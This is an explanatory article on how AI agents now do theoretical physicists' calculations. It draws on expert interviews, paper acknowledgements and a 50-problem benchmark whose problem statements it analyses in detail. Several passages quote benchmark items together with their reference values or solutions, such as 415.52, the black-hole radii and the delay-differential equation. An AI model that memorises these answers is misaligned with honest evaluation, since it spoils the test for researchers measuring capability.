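# How AI performs theoretical physicists' calculations, and what work is left for them

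## The interviews and the stages of a theoretical physicist's work

Theoretical physicists use mathematics to explain and predict natural phenomena, while experimental physicists measure them. Theorists propose laws, work out their consequences, and compare those consequences with observation. Working out one result can take a year and hundreds of pages of algebra, and students have long entered the profession by learning to do this kind of calculation without mistakes. During 2026, AI systems based on large language models (programs that companies train first on vast amounts of text and then to solve problems) became able to do much of this calculation.

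On 17 November 2026 the online newsletter Understanding AI published *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, by the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans (2026). Its main claim, given in the subtitle, is that "AI can now do the calculations", and Kagan-Kans then asks what is left for theoretical physicists. A calculation here means deriving a definite formula or number from a stated theory and stated assumptions. Kagan-Kans supports the claim with a test of 50 unpublished research problems, of which the best AI system solved 49. One of the test's organisers told him that AI had more or less reached the "ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do". Kagan-Kans is more cautious about the rest of physics, because it depends on experiments in the real world and its deepest questions are so open that nobody can say how quickly AI will help with them.

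### The experts

*数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), on the Chinese site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), retold the article and named six of the seven experts. Suvrat Raju, who organised the test with a colleague, is a professor at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru. Raju studies black holes and quantum gravity, a theory not yet established that would make gravity and quantum mechanics consistent. Daniel Harlow works on the same subjects at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Juan Maldacena, of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, proposed in 1997 that a theory with gravity inside a region of space can be equivalent to a theory without gravity on the region's boundary, much as a flat hologram encodes a solid scene. Andreas Karch, at the University of Texas at Austin, works on consequences of that idea.

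Matthew Schwartz of Harvard works closer to experiment and calculates what particle colliders should detect. Scott Aaronson, also at Austin, is a theoretical computer scientist rather than a physicist. He studies quantum computing and computational complexity, which concerns how the effort of solving a problem grows with its size. A week after the interviews appeared, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that what the physicists were expecting had already happened in his field. Anthropic and OpenAI had released, on the same day, separate proofs of a conjecture that complexity theorists had pursued since the late 1970s.

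Seven people are a small sample, and a journalist picked them. Four of the six named experts work on quantum gravity or close to it, so fluids, materials and biological physics are barely represented, if at all. The testimonies are also not all independent. Karch contributed to Raju's test and co-wrote the paper about it, so their agreement on its difficulty is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected people would be.

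Some of the experts also have ties to AI companies. According to *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен* (Чанг [Chang], 2026), the Russian translation of a New York Times report, Karch has a free subscription from OpenAI, Schwartz has free use of Anthropic's models, and Raju was on sabbatical at Google DeepMind when the test began. A podcast about the effects of advanced AI sponsored the article. None of this affects whether a calculation is correct, and the system that came first in Raju's test was OpenAI's, not Google's. The ties matter more for the experts' impressions of how fast the field is changing, because a physicist who can run agents all day for free will see more of their successes than a colleague who pays.

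Company ties do not reliably predict who is optimistic about AI, though. At a meeting that Physics World covered in March 2026, Schwartz, the university professor, was optimistic, while Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking in a personal capacity, objected that asking good questions was still entirely a human skill. Chang's report describes physicists who avoid AI altogether because they do not want to train it by accident. A journalist writing about how physicists use AI is unlikely to interview many of them.

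### From a theory to a checked number

Calculation is only part of a theoretical physicist's work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), the paper that reports Raju's test, describes the stages in order. Theorists build a theory of some part of the world, ask a question of it, turn the question into a concrete calculation, and then carry out the calculation and check it. A swinging pendulum is simple enough to illustrate each stage with numbers.

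The theory consists of Newton's laws of motion plus some decisions about what to ignore. Suppose that the string has no weight and does not stretch, that the bob at its end is a single point, and that there is no air. The motion then obeys one equation:

θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ

Here θ is the angle between the string and the vertical, θ″ is the angle's acceleration, L is the length of the string, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared near the ground.

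A physicist could ask many questions about this equation, most of them dull. A good one is whether a wide swing takes longer than a narrow one. Clockmakers cared because, if it does, a pendulum clock's rate changes whenever its swing widens or narrows.

That question has no numerical answer until someone specifies the length (1 metre), the starting position (60 degrees from the vertical, released at rest) and the meaning of "a swing". Physicists count the trip there and back, while clockmakers often count one way only, so two people could both calculate correctly and get answers that differ by a factor of two.

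Now the calculation can start. For small angles, measured in radians, sin θ is almost equal to θ. At 10 degrees the replacement is off by about half a percent, at 60 degrees by 21 percent. With θ in place of sin θ the equation becomes easy, and the time for a full swing is

T₀ = 2π√(L/g) = 2.006 seconds.

The width has dropped out of the formula, which would suggest that it makes no difference. But this is a result about narrow swings only. *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (2025) uses the same replacement as its example of an approximation in physics. In a formal proof every step must follow from the axioms; a physicist may put something slightly false in place of something true, given a good reason to think that the error is small. At 60 degrees there is no such reason, so the answer needs corrections:

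T = T₀ (1 + θ₀²/16 + 11θ₀⁴/3072 + …)

The starting angle θ₀ is 1.047 radians. The first correction raises the time from 2.006 to 2.144 seconds, and the second raises it to 2.152. The exact value is 2.153, so the wide swing takes about 7 percent longer than a small one.

Some checks test the mathematics. L/g has the units of time squared, as it must. The formula returns to 2.006 seconds as the starting angle shrinks, and a computer simulation that follows the bob through tiny steps of time also gives 2.153 seconds. Timing the swings with a stopwatch tests whether the formula describes a real pendulum. For ten swings from 60 degrees, it predicts 21.5 seconds, while the narrow-swing formula predicts 20.1, a difference anyone can measure. If the string were elastic, the measured time could disagree with the prediction even though the algebra was right. Marcela Carena, who directs the Perimeter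 Institute for theoretical physics in Canada, made the same point about the whole subject when she told the New York Times that a theory can be free of contradictions and still not be the one that describes nature.

### What the agents are

A language model by itself only produces text. Chandra and colleagues use "AI agent" to mean a language model together with a harness, the software that gives the model tools so that it can run code, read files and search the web. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are harnesses, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are models that run inside them. Given the 60-degree pendulum, an agent might write and run a short program that steps through the motion, then compare the output, 2.153, with the formula. A model without tools has to get each line of a long derivation right, with no way to check for mistakes outside its own text.

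Companies measure and price this work in tokens, units of text roughly as long as a short word or part of one. When Chandra and colleagues ran Astra in Codex with web access, it used about 37 million tokens on the 50 problems, of which it wrote fewer than one million. The rest was input, such as program output and web pages, most of it text that the system had already processed and could reuse at a lower price. The total cost was about 116 dollars.

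### The calculations that physicists hand over

Quantum field theory illustrates what the experts are discussing better than a pendulum, which is too simple to need an AI agent. As Chandra and colleagues remark, it readily supplies hard calculations with verifiable answers, which some other areas do not. A field is a quantity that has a value at every point in space, like the temperature in a room. Quantum field theory treats each kind of particle as an excitation of a field, so an electron is one unit of disturbance in the electron field. Physicists use this framework for every known force except gravity.

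When two particles collide, physicists can predict only how likely each outcome is. For each outcome, they calculate a number called a scattering amplitude, whose squared size gives the probability. They can almost never calculate the amplitude exactly, so they start with a simple approximation and add a series of corrections, as with the wide pendulum. They draw the corrections as diagrams, sort them by the number of closed loops, and call the level of approximation the loop order.

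Each further loop makes the result more precise and the work much harder. The strength of the electron's magnetism is the classic example. The one-loop correction comes from a single diagram and changes the value by about a tenth of a percent. Two loops add 7 more diagrams, three loops 72, four loops 891 and five loops 12,672. Each diagram represents an integral that somebody has to evaluate.

A second Chinese article, 虎嗅网's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), counts loop integrals and scattering amplitudes among the tasks that fill a theorist's day, in which the rules are fixed and an answer exists but the derivation is long and easy to get wrong. Schwartz looked for a task of this sort to try on an AI model. In *vibe physics*, an account on Anthropic's website, Schwartz explains why a highly technical collider prediction was suitable. The theory and the question already existed, and the physics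 was understood in principle, so only a careful, complete treatment was missing.

An AI agent that does calculations helps more when they make up more of a project, and their share varies a great deal between the experts' fields. In the second Chinese article, Harlow describes quantum gravity as a field where nearly all the effort goes into finding out what to do, and perhaps 95 percent of the work is over by the time there is something to calculate. If that figure is taken literally, an agent that calculates instantly would shorten one of Harlow's hundred-day projects to 95 days, while it would shorten a hundred-day project with eighty days of integrals to twenty days.

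This arithmetic holds only if the rest of the work stays the same, which seems doubtful. Physicists often discover that a question is bad by trying to calculate something with it. If a trial calculation costs a few dollars and takes an afternoon, a theorist can try ten half-formed questions instead of one, and some of the calculating becomes part of the 95 percent.

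## How physicists use AI agents for calculations day to day

Juan Maldacena told Kagan-Kans that he uses AI "to do some calculations, search the literature", and that more and more physicists find it helpful with calculations that used to be too long. Many theorists now describe such help in their papers' acknowledgements. These often give more detail than an interview about which tasks physicists hand over, but they leave out the calculations that never worked out.

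Some acknowledgments of AI are very short. By Kagan-Kans's count, Maldacena acknowledged OpenAI's models in two papers in 2026. One of them, *Renormalization in Liouville gravity and stochastic inflation* (Cotler, Ivo and Maldacena, 2026), is about how to measure volume in a space that random fluctuations stretch and shrink at every scale. The physicists thank "Chat-GPT for discussions" in the same list as their human colleagues, so a reader cannot tell whether the model worked out any of the formulas. Kagan-Kans also reports that Edward Witten, the most-cited living theorist, has credited Claude Opus in recent papers, but does not say what Witten used it for.

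*A Double-Scaling Large-d Saddle of BFSS/BMN Matrix Quantum Mechanics* (2026) lists what its sole author used ChatGPT-5.5 for. The model edited the language, produced LaTeX (the typesetting code in which physicists write papers), did the kind of algebra that the program Mathematica does, and found and reviewed references. The author valued it more for testing and refining ideas in conversation, which human collaborators would often have done.

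### Long algebra

Physicists who give algebra to AI often already have the idea and need to work it through pages of terms. *Proof of the Penrose Conjecture for Maximally Parameterized Initial Data Sets* (2026) is an example. The conjecture states that a space containing black holes must have at least a certain total mass, which depends on the area of the black holes' surfaces. In early February 2026, the researchers worked without AI to derive a special case of a new identity, an equation that holds for all values of its variables. Extending it to a family of cases took algebra that they call "quite messy", and Claude helped them with it from the middle of the month. They also had Claude check every identity algebraically and numerically to catch typos and sign errors.

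*A local action for Kodaira–Spencer gravity* (2026) has a single author, who delegated more of the work to AI. The main idea was the author's own, and Claude Opus 5.5 helped with everything else, from the literature search to the explicit computations and the writing. Claude also proposed the interpretation that fills one section of the paper. The first version of that interpretation was highly involved, and it took many rounds of revision to make it reasonably simple. The author then gave the full draft to GPT-6, a model from a different company, which reviewed the manuscript and independently rederived some of the formulas.

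In some projects the model found the argument and physicists completed or checked it. The proof strategy in *Stringy Corrections from Gravity* (2026) came largely from ChatGPT 6.1 Sol Ultra, which also did all the computations leading up to one of the paper's equations. The model left many steps unjustified, and the physicists supplied the justifications. They published its original output with the paper, so anyone can see how much was missing. For *Cosmic Censorship in the Landscape of SUSY-Broken AdS Vacua* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the first to prove one of the theorems, and the physicists then had to understand and verify the proof. By contrast, for *The cosmological necklace problem* (2026), physicists used Claude and ChatGPT for simulations and for developing arguments, but did every derivation themselves.

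The notes usually name the models but say little about the set-up. *Topological Effects in Neural Network Field Theory* (2026) gives more detail. Its authors used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and ran parts of the project through Get Physics Done, an open-source workflow for AI-assisted research from the company Physical Superintelligence. *Expiscating the black hole singularity in holography* (2026) lists seven versions of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that its authors changed tools several times during the project. In *A Bound on Wormhole Probing Time from Holographic Multi-Entropy* (2026), one model, GPT-6 Astra, assisted with nearly everything, including the analytical calculations, code and manuscript, while the authors directed the analysis and tested the results for consistency.

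### Numerical scripts

A physicist who suspects that a general formula is true can test it on cases small enough for a computer to work out in full. If it fails on one, nobody needs to spend months trying to prove it. For *Geometric Quantization of the Giant Graviton Master Moduli Space* (2026), people produced the conjectures and then tested them with Python programs that ChatGPT and Claude had written. *Landau-Ginzburg description of an exceptional N=1 minimal model* (2026) also used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to write its numerical code and for independent checks of equations.

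Few of these notes record how much time the scripts saved, but a case from mathematics gives one measurement. In *Using Large Language Models as a Co-Author in Undergraduate Quantum Group Research*, Kuan (2026) describes having Claude Opus 4.6, run from the command line, write an entire paper. One computation had taken 60 hours with a Python program from 2023. Claude's version took less than a minute on a laptop, making it at least 3,600 times faster. It was faster because Claude organised the problem better, using the mathematics package SageMath and setting up the central table of the calculation so that most entries were zero and the software could invert it exactly. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the old program was, so it doesn't indicate what a physicist with well-tuned code should expect. Kuan also found that Claude was bad at predicting how long its programs would run, and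 that it took differing mathematical conventions too literally.

### Searching the literature

*The Dark Side of the Periodic Table* (2026), a paper about dark matter, used Claude and ChatGPT for literature searches, fixing stubborn LaTeX errors, polishing the language and clarifying selected questions of physics, but not for any major calculation, according to its authors' note. A literature search is a small job, but its mistakes are hard to notice because a search that missed an important paper looks the same as one that found everything. A wrong sign in a calculation, by contrast, may show up when somebody puts in numbers.

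In *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*, Venugopalan and Kim (2026) describe a test of how well models know a difficult literature. The full study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, focused on a class of copper compounds that conduct electricity without resistance at up to about −140 degrees Celsius, far warmer than ordinary superconductors. Physicists have argued for decades about why these compounds do this, and thousands of papers support competing theories.

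A panel of experts wrote 67 questions to test six AI systems. Some required a fact about a particular compound, others the evidence behind a disputed theory. Four of the systems, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Perplexity and Gemini Advanced Pro 1.5, had access to the web. The other two, Google's NotebookLM and a system the team built, answered from a fixed library of 1,726 sources. To assemble this library, twelve experts chose 15 review articles, which cite roughly 3,300 works. The team then used Gemini to separate the experimental papers among those works from the theoretical ones.

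The experts graded the answers without knowing which system had produced them. They marked balance, completeness, brevity, evidence and the relevance of any images separately, giving 2 for good, 1 for acceptable and 0 for bad. NotebookLM came first overall and the team's own system second. NotebookLM was the most long-winded of the six, but it scored highest for evidence. The top three for balance and completeness were these two and Gemini. The systems that relied on the web tended to mix established theories with highly speculative ones. More generally, the models often failed to detect that later work had disproved a hypothesis, and they missed relevant papers that did not contain the exact wording of the question.

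The ranking probably depends more on the libraries than on the models, because experts had already done part of the winning systems' work by choosing their sources. The study was also Google's, and a Google product won, although the masked grading makes favouritism less likely. A bigger problem is that the team accessed the models in December 2024, almost two years before Astra and Opus 5.5, so the scores don't show how well today's agents search. Giving an agent a list of trusted sources may still be good practice.

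### Redoing old work

Some physicists test an AI model on a problem that once took them a great deal of effort. The core of Emre Onur Kahya's doctoral thesis was a quantum gravity calculation that took him a year and 500 pages by hand. In October 2026 Kahya, a professor at Istanbul Technical University, wrote on X that Claude Opus 5.5 had reproduced it in 10 hours. According to 虎嗅网's second article, Claude also produced a paper and the code, and found errors in the original that did not affect its conclusion. Kahya asked what purpose academic toil would serve from now on, and more than 570,000 people viewed the post.

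If a working year has about 2,000 hours, Claude was roughly 200 times faster. But Claude received a problem that somebody had already shown to be solvable, whereas Kahya, as a student, did not know whether the calculation would work out. Theses are usually public, so Claude may also have encountered the result in its training data or on the web. Still, memory would not easily explain the errors Claude found, which is the best reason to think it did much of the calculation afresh. The account is Kahya's own, and nobody has published a controlled replication.

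Alex Lupsasca, who studies black holes, had a similar experience with an older model. He had recently found hidden symmetries in the equation that describes how a black hole responds to tidal forces, the kind the Moon exerts on the oceans. The symmetries, which had taken months to find, explain why one well-known tidal effect vanishes. OpenAI's *How Alex Lupsasca learned to trust AI for real physics* (2026) reports that GPT-5 Pro, given the equation and minimal guidance, returned the same symmetries after about 18 minutes. Lupsasca has since joined OpenAI, and the company chose to publicise this success, so it is weak evidence about how often such attempts work. Karch sends Astra one of his old papers each day to look for errors.

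### Many problems at once

A theorist working by hand can usually pursue only a few calculations at a time. Agents remove that limit. Karch told Kagan-Kans that he always has his agent do something, and that "it's pretty much running 24 hours a day."

In March 2026, Schwartz described on Anthropic's website how he had guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a single collider calculation. By October, when Kagan-Kans interviewed him, he had to stop and count his open sessions, and 虎嗅网's retelling gives the total as 20. Each session was working on a different problem with 10 to 20 agents, so 200 to 400 agents were running at once. Schwartz's own time is still limited, since spending even 20 minutes a day on each problem would take him almost seven hours.

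Younger physicists may be the heaviest users. Igor Klebanov, a Princeton professor who has not used AI for long, says in Chang's report that his students talk to it around the clock and are too excited to sleep properly.

### Who pays for it

Hundreds of agents use a lot of tokens. In Raju's test, Astra cost a little over two dollars a problem on average. At that price, 300 agents each finishing one such problem an hour would cost about 700 dollars an hour. Schwartz uses other models for other tasks, so his actual bill could be very different, but few university physicists could pay anything close to 700 dollars an hour from a research grant.

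OpenAI gives Karch a free high-tier subscription because, according to Kagan-Kans, the company likes to see physicists using its models. In 虎嗅网's retelling, Schwartz got his free tokens after Anthropic asked what he would do with more of them. He answered that he did not know and would have to try.

Less prominent users also receive free access. *Expiscating the black hole singularity in holography* reports that one author used OpenAI's models at no charge through the ChatGPT for Academic Researchers programme. *StringQFT* (2026), a textbook meant for use with AI, thanks Anthropic for a Claude Max plan early in the project. *Stringy Corrections from Gravity* credits the core of its proof to an OpenAI model, although Google gave one of its authors free access to its Gemini 4 models.

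### Physicists who stay away

Sarah Demers, who chairs the physics department at Yale, has never typed anything into Claude or ChatGPT. In Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures*, she objects that companies trained these models on other people's writing, probably including her own, and that the models do not properly credit their sources. She co-wrote a book on physics and dance, and worries that readers who get its ideas from a chatbot will no longer write to her, because she learns from those conversations. She also will not let a model write her emails, because when one is difficult to write, she needs to think through why.

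Demers, an experimental physicist, says that AI tools are "massively speeding up calculations" in theoretical physics, and her own group has funding to try AI agents on an experiment at Fermilab, near Chicago. But she says language models would not solve the problems she has in her present role. A theorist with a year of algebra ahead would lose much more by not using them.

The physicists in Chang's report who avoid AI so as not to train it have a narrower objection, which settings that exclude conversations from training partly address. The conversations with Claude for the paper on the Penrose conjecture took place under such settings. The settings don't affect the books and papers that companies have already used. They also don't help Janna Levin, an astrophysicist at Barnard College, who told the New York Times little about her current work because she feared that somebody else would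 type the idea into a model and publish the result first.

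## Stating a physics problem so that the answer can be checked

Physicists who hand a calculation to an AI agent have to write down details that a colleague would already know or would ask about. The pendulum question, for instance, had no numerical answer until somebody said what counts as a swing. A problem is well posed if its statement, including its conventions, fixes a single answer. A physicist working alongside the agent can clear up a vague statement in a few extra messages. But when the agent works alone for hours, or when somebody grades its answer, a vague statement can make a correct calculation look wrong.

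Chandra and colleagues published all 50 problems in Raju's test, so it is a good place to see how physicists write these statements. They graded the agents against human-supplied reference answers, which they keep in a separate online repository.

### Where the problems came from

The organisers asked contributors for problems related to current research. Each problem had to have a known solution that was simple to verify, difficult to guess, and impossible to look up in the published literature or anywhere else.

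Few problems meet all three. Physicists want to publish the interesting problems they solve, and the organisers advised contributors to publish important results rather than donate them to the test. So some contributors sent calculations from their research notes that they had not bothered to publish. More often, contributors changed the parameters of a problem from one of their recent papers. One such paper was about heavy particles drifting around a pair of whirlpools, where the speed of the flow falls off as 1/r with the distance r. The contributor changed this to 1/rⁿ, with n = 1.5. Whoever wrote the original code can solve the new version by editing that code, but anyone else must first find the paper, understand it and rebuild the calculation.

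Supervisors often give this exercise to new graduate students, and researchers sometimes get a minor paper out of it. It requires accuracy and familiarity with the literature, but not much originality.

The third criterion guards against contamination, which occurs when a model has been trained on a test's answers or can look them up. The organisers asked contributors to hold back their solutions for a while, but they could not stop other people from working on the same problems. A solution to one problem, about how much energy passes through an interface between two systems, appeared in a broader study shortly after the test. Some contributors had also used AI tools while solving their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out that answers leaked that way.

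### Theory, conventions and units

Some of the 50 problem statements run to several pages, mostly because they spell out conventions. One quantum field theory problem, on how the strength of an interaction changes with energy, specifies the sign of the time term in the spacetime metric, the normalisation of the symmetry generators, and whether one vertex carries an extra factor of two. Textbooks differ on such choices, and each can change the final coefficients.

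In a problem about the electrons in boron and magnesium atoms, the contributor prescribes one of two standard approximations for the forces between electrons, because their results differ by more than the permitted error. The electron density must be given in electrons per unit volume, not as the number of electrons in a thin shell at a given radius, which physicists also often plot. In a follow-up problem about the energy of a crystal, the agent must use the repeating block of atoms exactly as supplied, because a block twice as large describes the same crystal but has twice the energy.

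Long statements can also make a problem easier. The one about atoms includes a warning that several natural ways of setting up the equations give badly wrong energies, and it requires the agent to test its program on a case with a known solution. A student would have to learn both things from experience. The black-string problem below, by contrast, is two sentences long. The 50 problems therefore vary both in how hard the physics is and in how much the contributor has already done for the agent.

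### Turning a formula into a number

Theorists usually want a formula, but formulas are hard to grade because the same one can take many forms, and agents may choose different symbols for the same quantity. Chandra and colleagues therefore supplied values for the quantities in each problem, including some that do not affect the answer, and asked for numbers. They had considered having a language model translate each answer into standard notation and compare it with the reference using an algebra program, but decided against it because the translation could introduce errors.

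In one scattering-amplitude problem, the task is to derive two relations between the coefficients of an amplitude, valid at every mass level of the theory. The contributor then picks level 3 in seven dimensions, supplies all but one of the coefficients in each relation, and asks for 108 times the first missing coefficient plus 67 times the second. The relations give 13/4 and 26/27 for the missing coefficients, so the answer is about 415.52. That number is easy to check and very hard to guess, but an agent can also get it by working out level 3 alone, without deriving the general relations that the contributor wanted.

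Making an answer hard to guess can introduce a flaw into the question. In a problem about the space near a black hole's horizon, two labels describe how each part of the space curves, and the contributor defines both as −1, 0 or +1. The agent then has to calculate two radii with the labels set to 3 and 2. This gives radii of about 2.90 and 2.25, whereas setting both labels to 1 would have given 2 and √2, which somebody might well guess. The algebra still works, but a careful physicist could reasonably reply that the question contradicts itself, because its own definition doesn't allow labels of 3 and 2.

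### An axion in a solid

Axions are hypothetical light particles that may make up dark matter. In this problem an axion interacts only with electric and magnetic fields, and this interaction can turn it into a photon, a particle of light. The original task was to find a formula for how often this happens inside an ordinary solid with no external electric field. The formula had to contain the solid's dielectric function ε, which describes how the solid responds to an electric field.

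The electric fields of the electrons make the conversion possible, and the solid absorbs part of the axion's energy. *Dynamic solar Primakoff process* (2023) treats the reverse process in the Sun, where a photon becomes an axion and passes some energy and momentum to the surrounding charged particles. How readily a solid absorbs a given energy depends on its energy loss function, Im[−1/ε], the imaginary part of −1/ε. This function also equals Im[ε]/|ε|², so two correct formulas for the rate can look quite different.

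To get a number, Chandra and colleagues added an idealised material:

Im[−1/ε(ω, q)] = (π/2) ω_p δ(ω − ω_p)

Here ω and q are the energy and momentum that the solid takes up, and ω_p, the plasma frequency, is the energy at which its electrons oscillate together. The symbol δ stands for an infinitely narrow spike, so this material can take up energy only in amounts of exactly ω_p, which the problem statement sets at 16.6 electronvolts (eV). Real solids respond over a range of energies. *Effective Field Theory for Dark Matter Absorption on Single Phonons* (2023) compares calculated loss functions with measured ones, and the calculated ones depend on the assumed width of their peaks. The spike removes this uncertainty because its width is fixed at zero.

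The statement also gives the strength of the axion's interaction, the solid's refractive index (1.5) and the axion's speed (a thousandth of the speed of light). The agent has to give the rate in eV for axion masses of 25 and 15 eV. A rate can be expressed in eV because the statement sets the speed of light and Planck's constant (divided by 2π) to 1. One eV then corresponds to about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ conversions per second, so an agent that answered in conversions per second would be off by that factor.

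At this speed an axion's kinetic energy is negligible, so nearly all its energy is in its mass. A 25 eV axion can give 16.6 eV to the solid and leave the photon with 8.4 eV, so the conversion happens at some small rate that depends on the full formula. A 15 eV axion would have to leave the photon with minus 1.6 eV, which is impossible, so the rate is zero. Zero would be easy to guess if it were the only answer requested, but it is useful as the second of two because an agent that puts 15 into the formula without checking whether the process can occur may get a different result.

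Looking up a formula is not enough either. *Absorption of Axion Dark Matter in a Magnetized Medium* (2023) solves a related case, with an external magnetic field of strength B₀:

Γ ≃ (g B₀)² Im[−1/ε(m_a)] / m_a

Γ is the rate, g is the strength of the interaction and m_a is the axion's mass. Here the solid absorbs all the axion's energy and no photon comes out, so for the idealised material the formula gives zero at both masses. The problem statement excludes an external electric field but does not mention an external magnetic field. A physicist would infer that there is no magnetic field because the statement gives no value for B₀, but another half-sentence would have made this explicit.

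The numerical version is also narrower than the original question, because its two numbers test only slow axions and the original covered fast ones too.

### The Page time of a black string

Black holes slowly give off radiation. Physicists measure how strongly the radiation and the black hole are linked quantum mechanically with a quantity called entanglement entropy. In Stephen Hawking's original calculation, this entropy kept growing until the black hole was gone, which would mean that information about whatever fell in was lost. If the information survives, the entropy must stop growing at some point, called the Page time after the physicist Don Page.

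Raju's problem is to find the Page time for a black string, a black hole stretched out along an extra dimension, between two walls called branes that meet at the defect. In such theories, the entropy is proportional to the area of a surface in the larger space, and when there are two candidate surfaces, the smaller one determines the entropy. One surface runs from the defect, through the black hole's interior, to the matching defect on the other side, and its area grows with time because the interior stretches. The other runs from the defect to a brane, and its area stays constant. The growing surface is smaller at first, and the Page time is when the two areas become equal.

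The two-sentence statement explains none of this, so the first step is to find *Information Transfer with a Gravitating Bath* (2020), by Karch, Raju and several colleagues. The paper extends earlier work on the Page time to the case where the region that collects the radiation also has gravity. In that case, the radiation cannot be separated from everything else by location, so the problem concerns the entropy between two parts of the whole system, not simply the entropy of the radiation.

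The paper's main calculation is in five dimensions and the problem is in four, so the second step is to adapt the equations. Let u be the distance from the defect, with the horizon at u = 1, and let μ be an angle that runs from one side of the space to the other. In four dimensions the area of the constant surface, per unit of length, is

A = ∫ √(1 + u′²/(u²h)) / (u sin²μ) dμ, with h = 1 − u²

where u′ is the rate at which u changes with μ. In five dimensions the denominator is u² sin³μ and h is 1 − u³. The temperature also changes, from 3/(4π) to 1/(2π). This explains the instruction to use units in which the temperature is 1/(2π): it just places the horizon at u = 1.

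The surface with the smallest area obeys a differential equation that nobody can solve with pen and paper. A computer can solve it except on a short stretch near each end of the surface, because some terms become infinite at the end points, for instance where u reaches zero at the defect. The third step is therefore to approximate the solution on those stretches with a series in powers of the distance from the end point.

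The last step is called shooting. The program picks a trial starting point on the brane and follows the equation for a surface that leaves the brane at a right angle. If the surface misses the defect, the program adjusts the starting point and tries again. The constant surface and the growing one both have infinite area near the defect, but the infinite parts are the same, so the difference between the two areas is finite. The Page time is how long the growing surface takes to close that gap.

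Raju, who already had the original calculation, needed about a day. Chandra and colleagues estimate that before modern agents, few experts had both the physics and numerical skills to do it, and that those experts would have taken several days.

The statement also has gaps. It places the branes at an angle of π/10, or 18 degrees, "from the vertical", while the 2020 paper measures the angle from the boundary of the space. If "vertical" means perpendicular to that boundary, the branes are 72 degrees from the boundary. In four dimensions, the paper's equations give a Page time only for branes within about 37 degrees of the boundary, so on this reading the question has no answer. An agent has to notice this and measure the 18 degrees from the boundary instead. It also has to assume that time runs forward on both sides of the black hole, as it does in the paper. Advancing time on only one side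 would give a number twice as large, the same problem as with the pendulum's swing.

### Whether the agent may search

Chandra and colleagues ran every problem once with web search and once without. They recommend the version with search to physicists who want an assistant, since an assistant should use existing papers and code. The version without search is more useful to companies that want to know how much physics a model learned in training.

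Whether a problem statement is complete depends on what the solver can read. One problem, about a black-hole-like geometry from a 2016 paper, gives values for symbols that are defined only in that paper. A human would have to read the paper before starting. For an agent without web access, the statement is complete only if the model learned those definitions in training. The contributor of the problems about atoms and crystals avoided this by giving the agent a folder of the papers it needed. A physicist who wants a reproducible result can do the same, because others will then know which papers the agent had.

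The reference answers are now online, so an agent could find them if someone repeats the test with unrestricted search.

### Two incomplete prompts

After the final runs, an automated analysis of the agents' answers revealed two prompts with missing conventions. In one, the agent has to derive a new series for π from a formula in string theory. The formula can subtract any number N of terms, and different choices of N give different series, but the prompt does not specify N. In the other, the agent has to describe a wormhole (a tunnel between two regions of space) and report a length in an abstract space whose points are the possible values of the theory's fields. The contributor did not specify the scale of that space, the unit of charge, or the values of some of the fields far from the wormhole.

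A question can have a definite answer even if the numbers involved depend on the choice of scale, as in the wormhole problem. The wormhole is free of singularities if the length falls on the right side of a critical value. Doubling the scale doubles both the length and the critical value, so physicists who choose different scales still agree about whether the wormhole has singularities. However, they would get different numbers, and the graders compare the numbers.

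Chandra and colleagues dealt with this by accepting the conventions that the agents had used. For the π series they allow N = 1 and N = 2, and advise anyone repeating the test to check other choices by hand. This is fair if each accepted convention is legitimate, but they settled on the list after seeing the answers, and an automatic check would fail a new agent that used a third sensible convention. They also warn that other ambiguities may remain undetected. Running a prompt several times, or with different models, and comparing the conventions used would be an easy way to find some of these before grading.

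### A curve in search of its equation

Every agent failed to solve one particular problem, at least partly because of how it was stated. It is an inverse problem, in which the agent sees a plotted curve and has to find the equation that produced it, whereas most physics calculations go from an equation to its consequences. The answer must be a differential equation with at most five terms, no derivative of order higher than 1, and round coefficients between −1000 and 1000, or 0 if no such equation exists.

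Most physicists would look for an equation that relates the curve's height to its slope at the same moment. The contributor had used this:

f′(t) = D^(1/5) f(t) − 5 D^(1/3) f(t) + 500 f(t − 1) + 550

The term f(t − 1) is a delay, so the slope at any moment depends on the height one unit of time earlier. D^(1/5) and D^(1/3) are fractional derivatives, operations partway between leaving a function unchanged and taking its slope, and they depend on the curve's whole past since time zero. The height was −1.1 before time zero, so for the first unit of time the delay term contributes 500 × (−1.1) = −550, which cancels the constant, and neither affects that part of the curve.

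Chandra and colleagues admit that this "plays upon the phrase" differential equation and might seem unfair. They kept the problem because researchers sometimes have to infer a process from imprecise data and may have to relax their first assumptions. That is a reasonable defence of inverse problems in general, but the agent had only a picture and a misleading description. A researcher with real data can usually take more measurements or find out something about the system. Other equations with similar coefficients also fit the curve, so the organisers could not reduce the answer to a number and would have accepted any equation whose curve looked close enough. In a separate private chat, GPT-6 Astra guessed that the equation needed delays and fractional derivatives, but it never searched thoroughly enough to find the coefficients.

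The statement would have been much better if it had listed the permitted types of term and specified how closely the curve had to match. Anyone could then check a proposed equation by solving it and measuring the difference.

### Physics without a checkable answer

A problem has a reference answer only if somebody has already solved it, so this format excludes open problems, including most of what physicists would like an agent to work on. It also excludes the stages of research that come before a calculation. If a calculation proves too hard, a good researcher may switch to a simpler one that is just as interesting, but an agent that did this in a graded test would be marked wrong.

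Explanations and proofs are also hard to check this way. One contributor asked for a proof about random walks, but the graders compared only three numbers. Another, a cosmologist, asked the agent whether it recognised a solution and what would happen if one of the extra dimensions' curved surfaces became a sphere. The graded version dropped the first question and turned the second into a choice between 1 and 0, which guessing would get right half the time. The same answer includes two other numbers, which make it unlikely that the agent would pass by luck but do not test whether it understood the reason.

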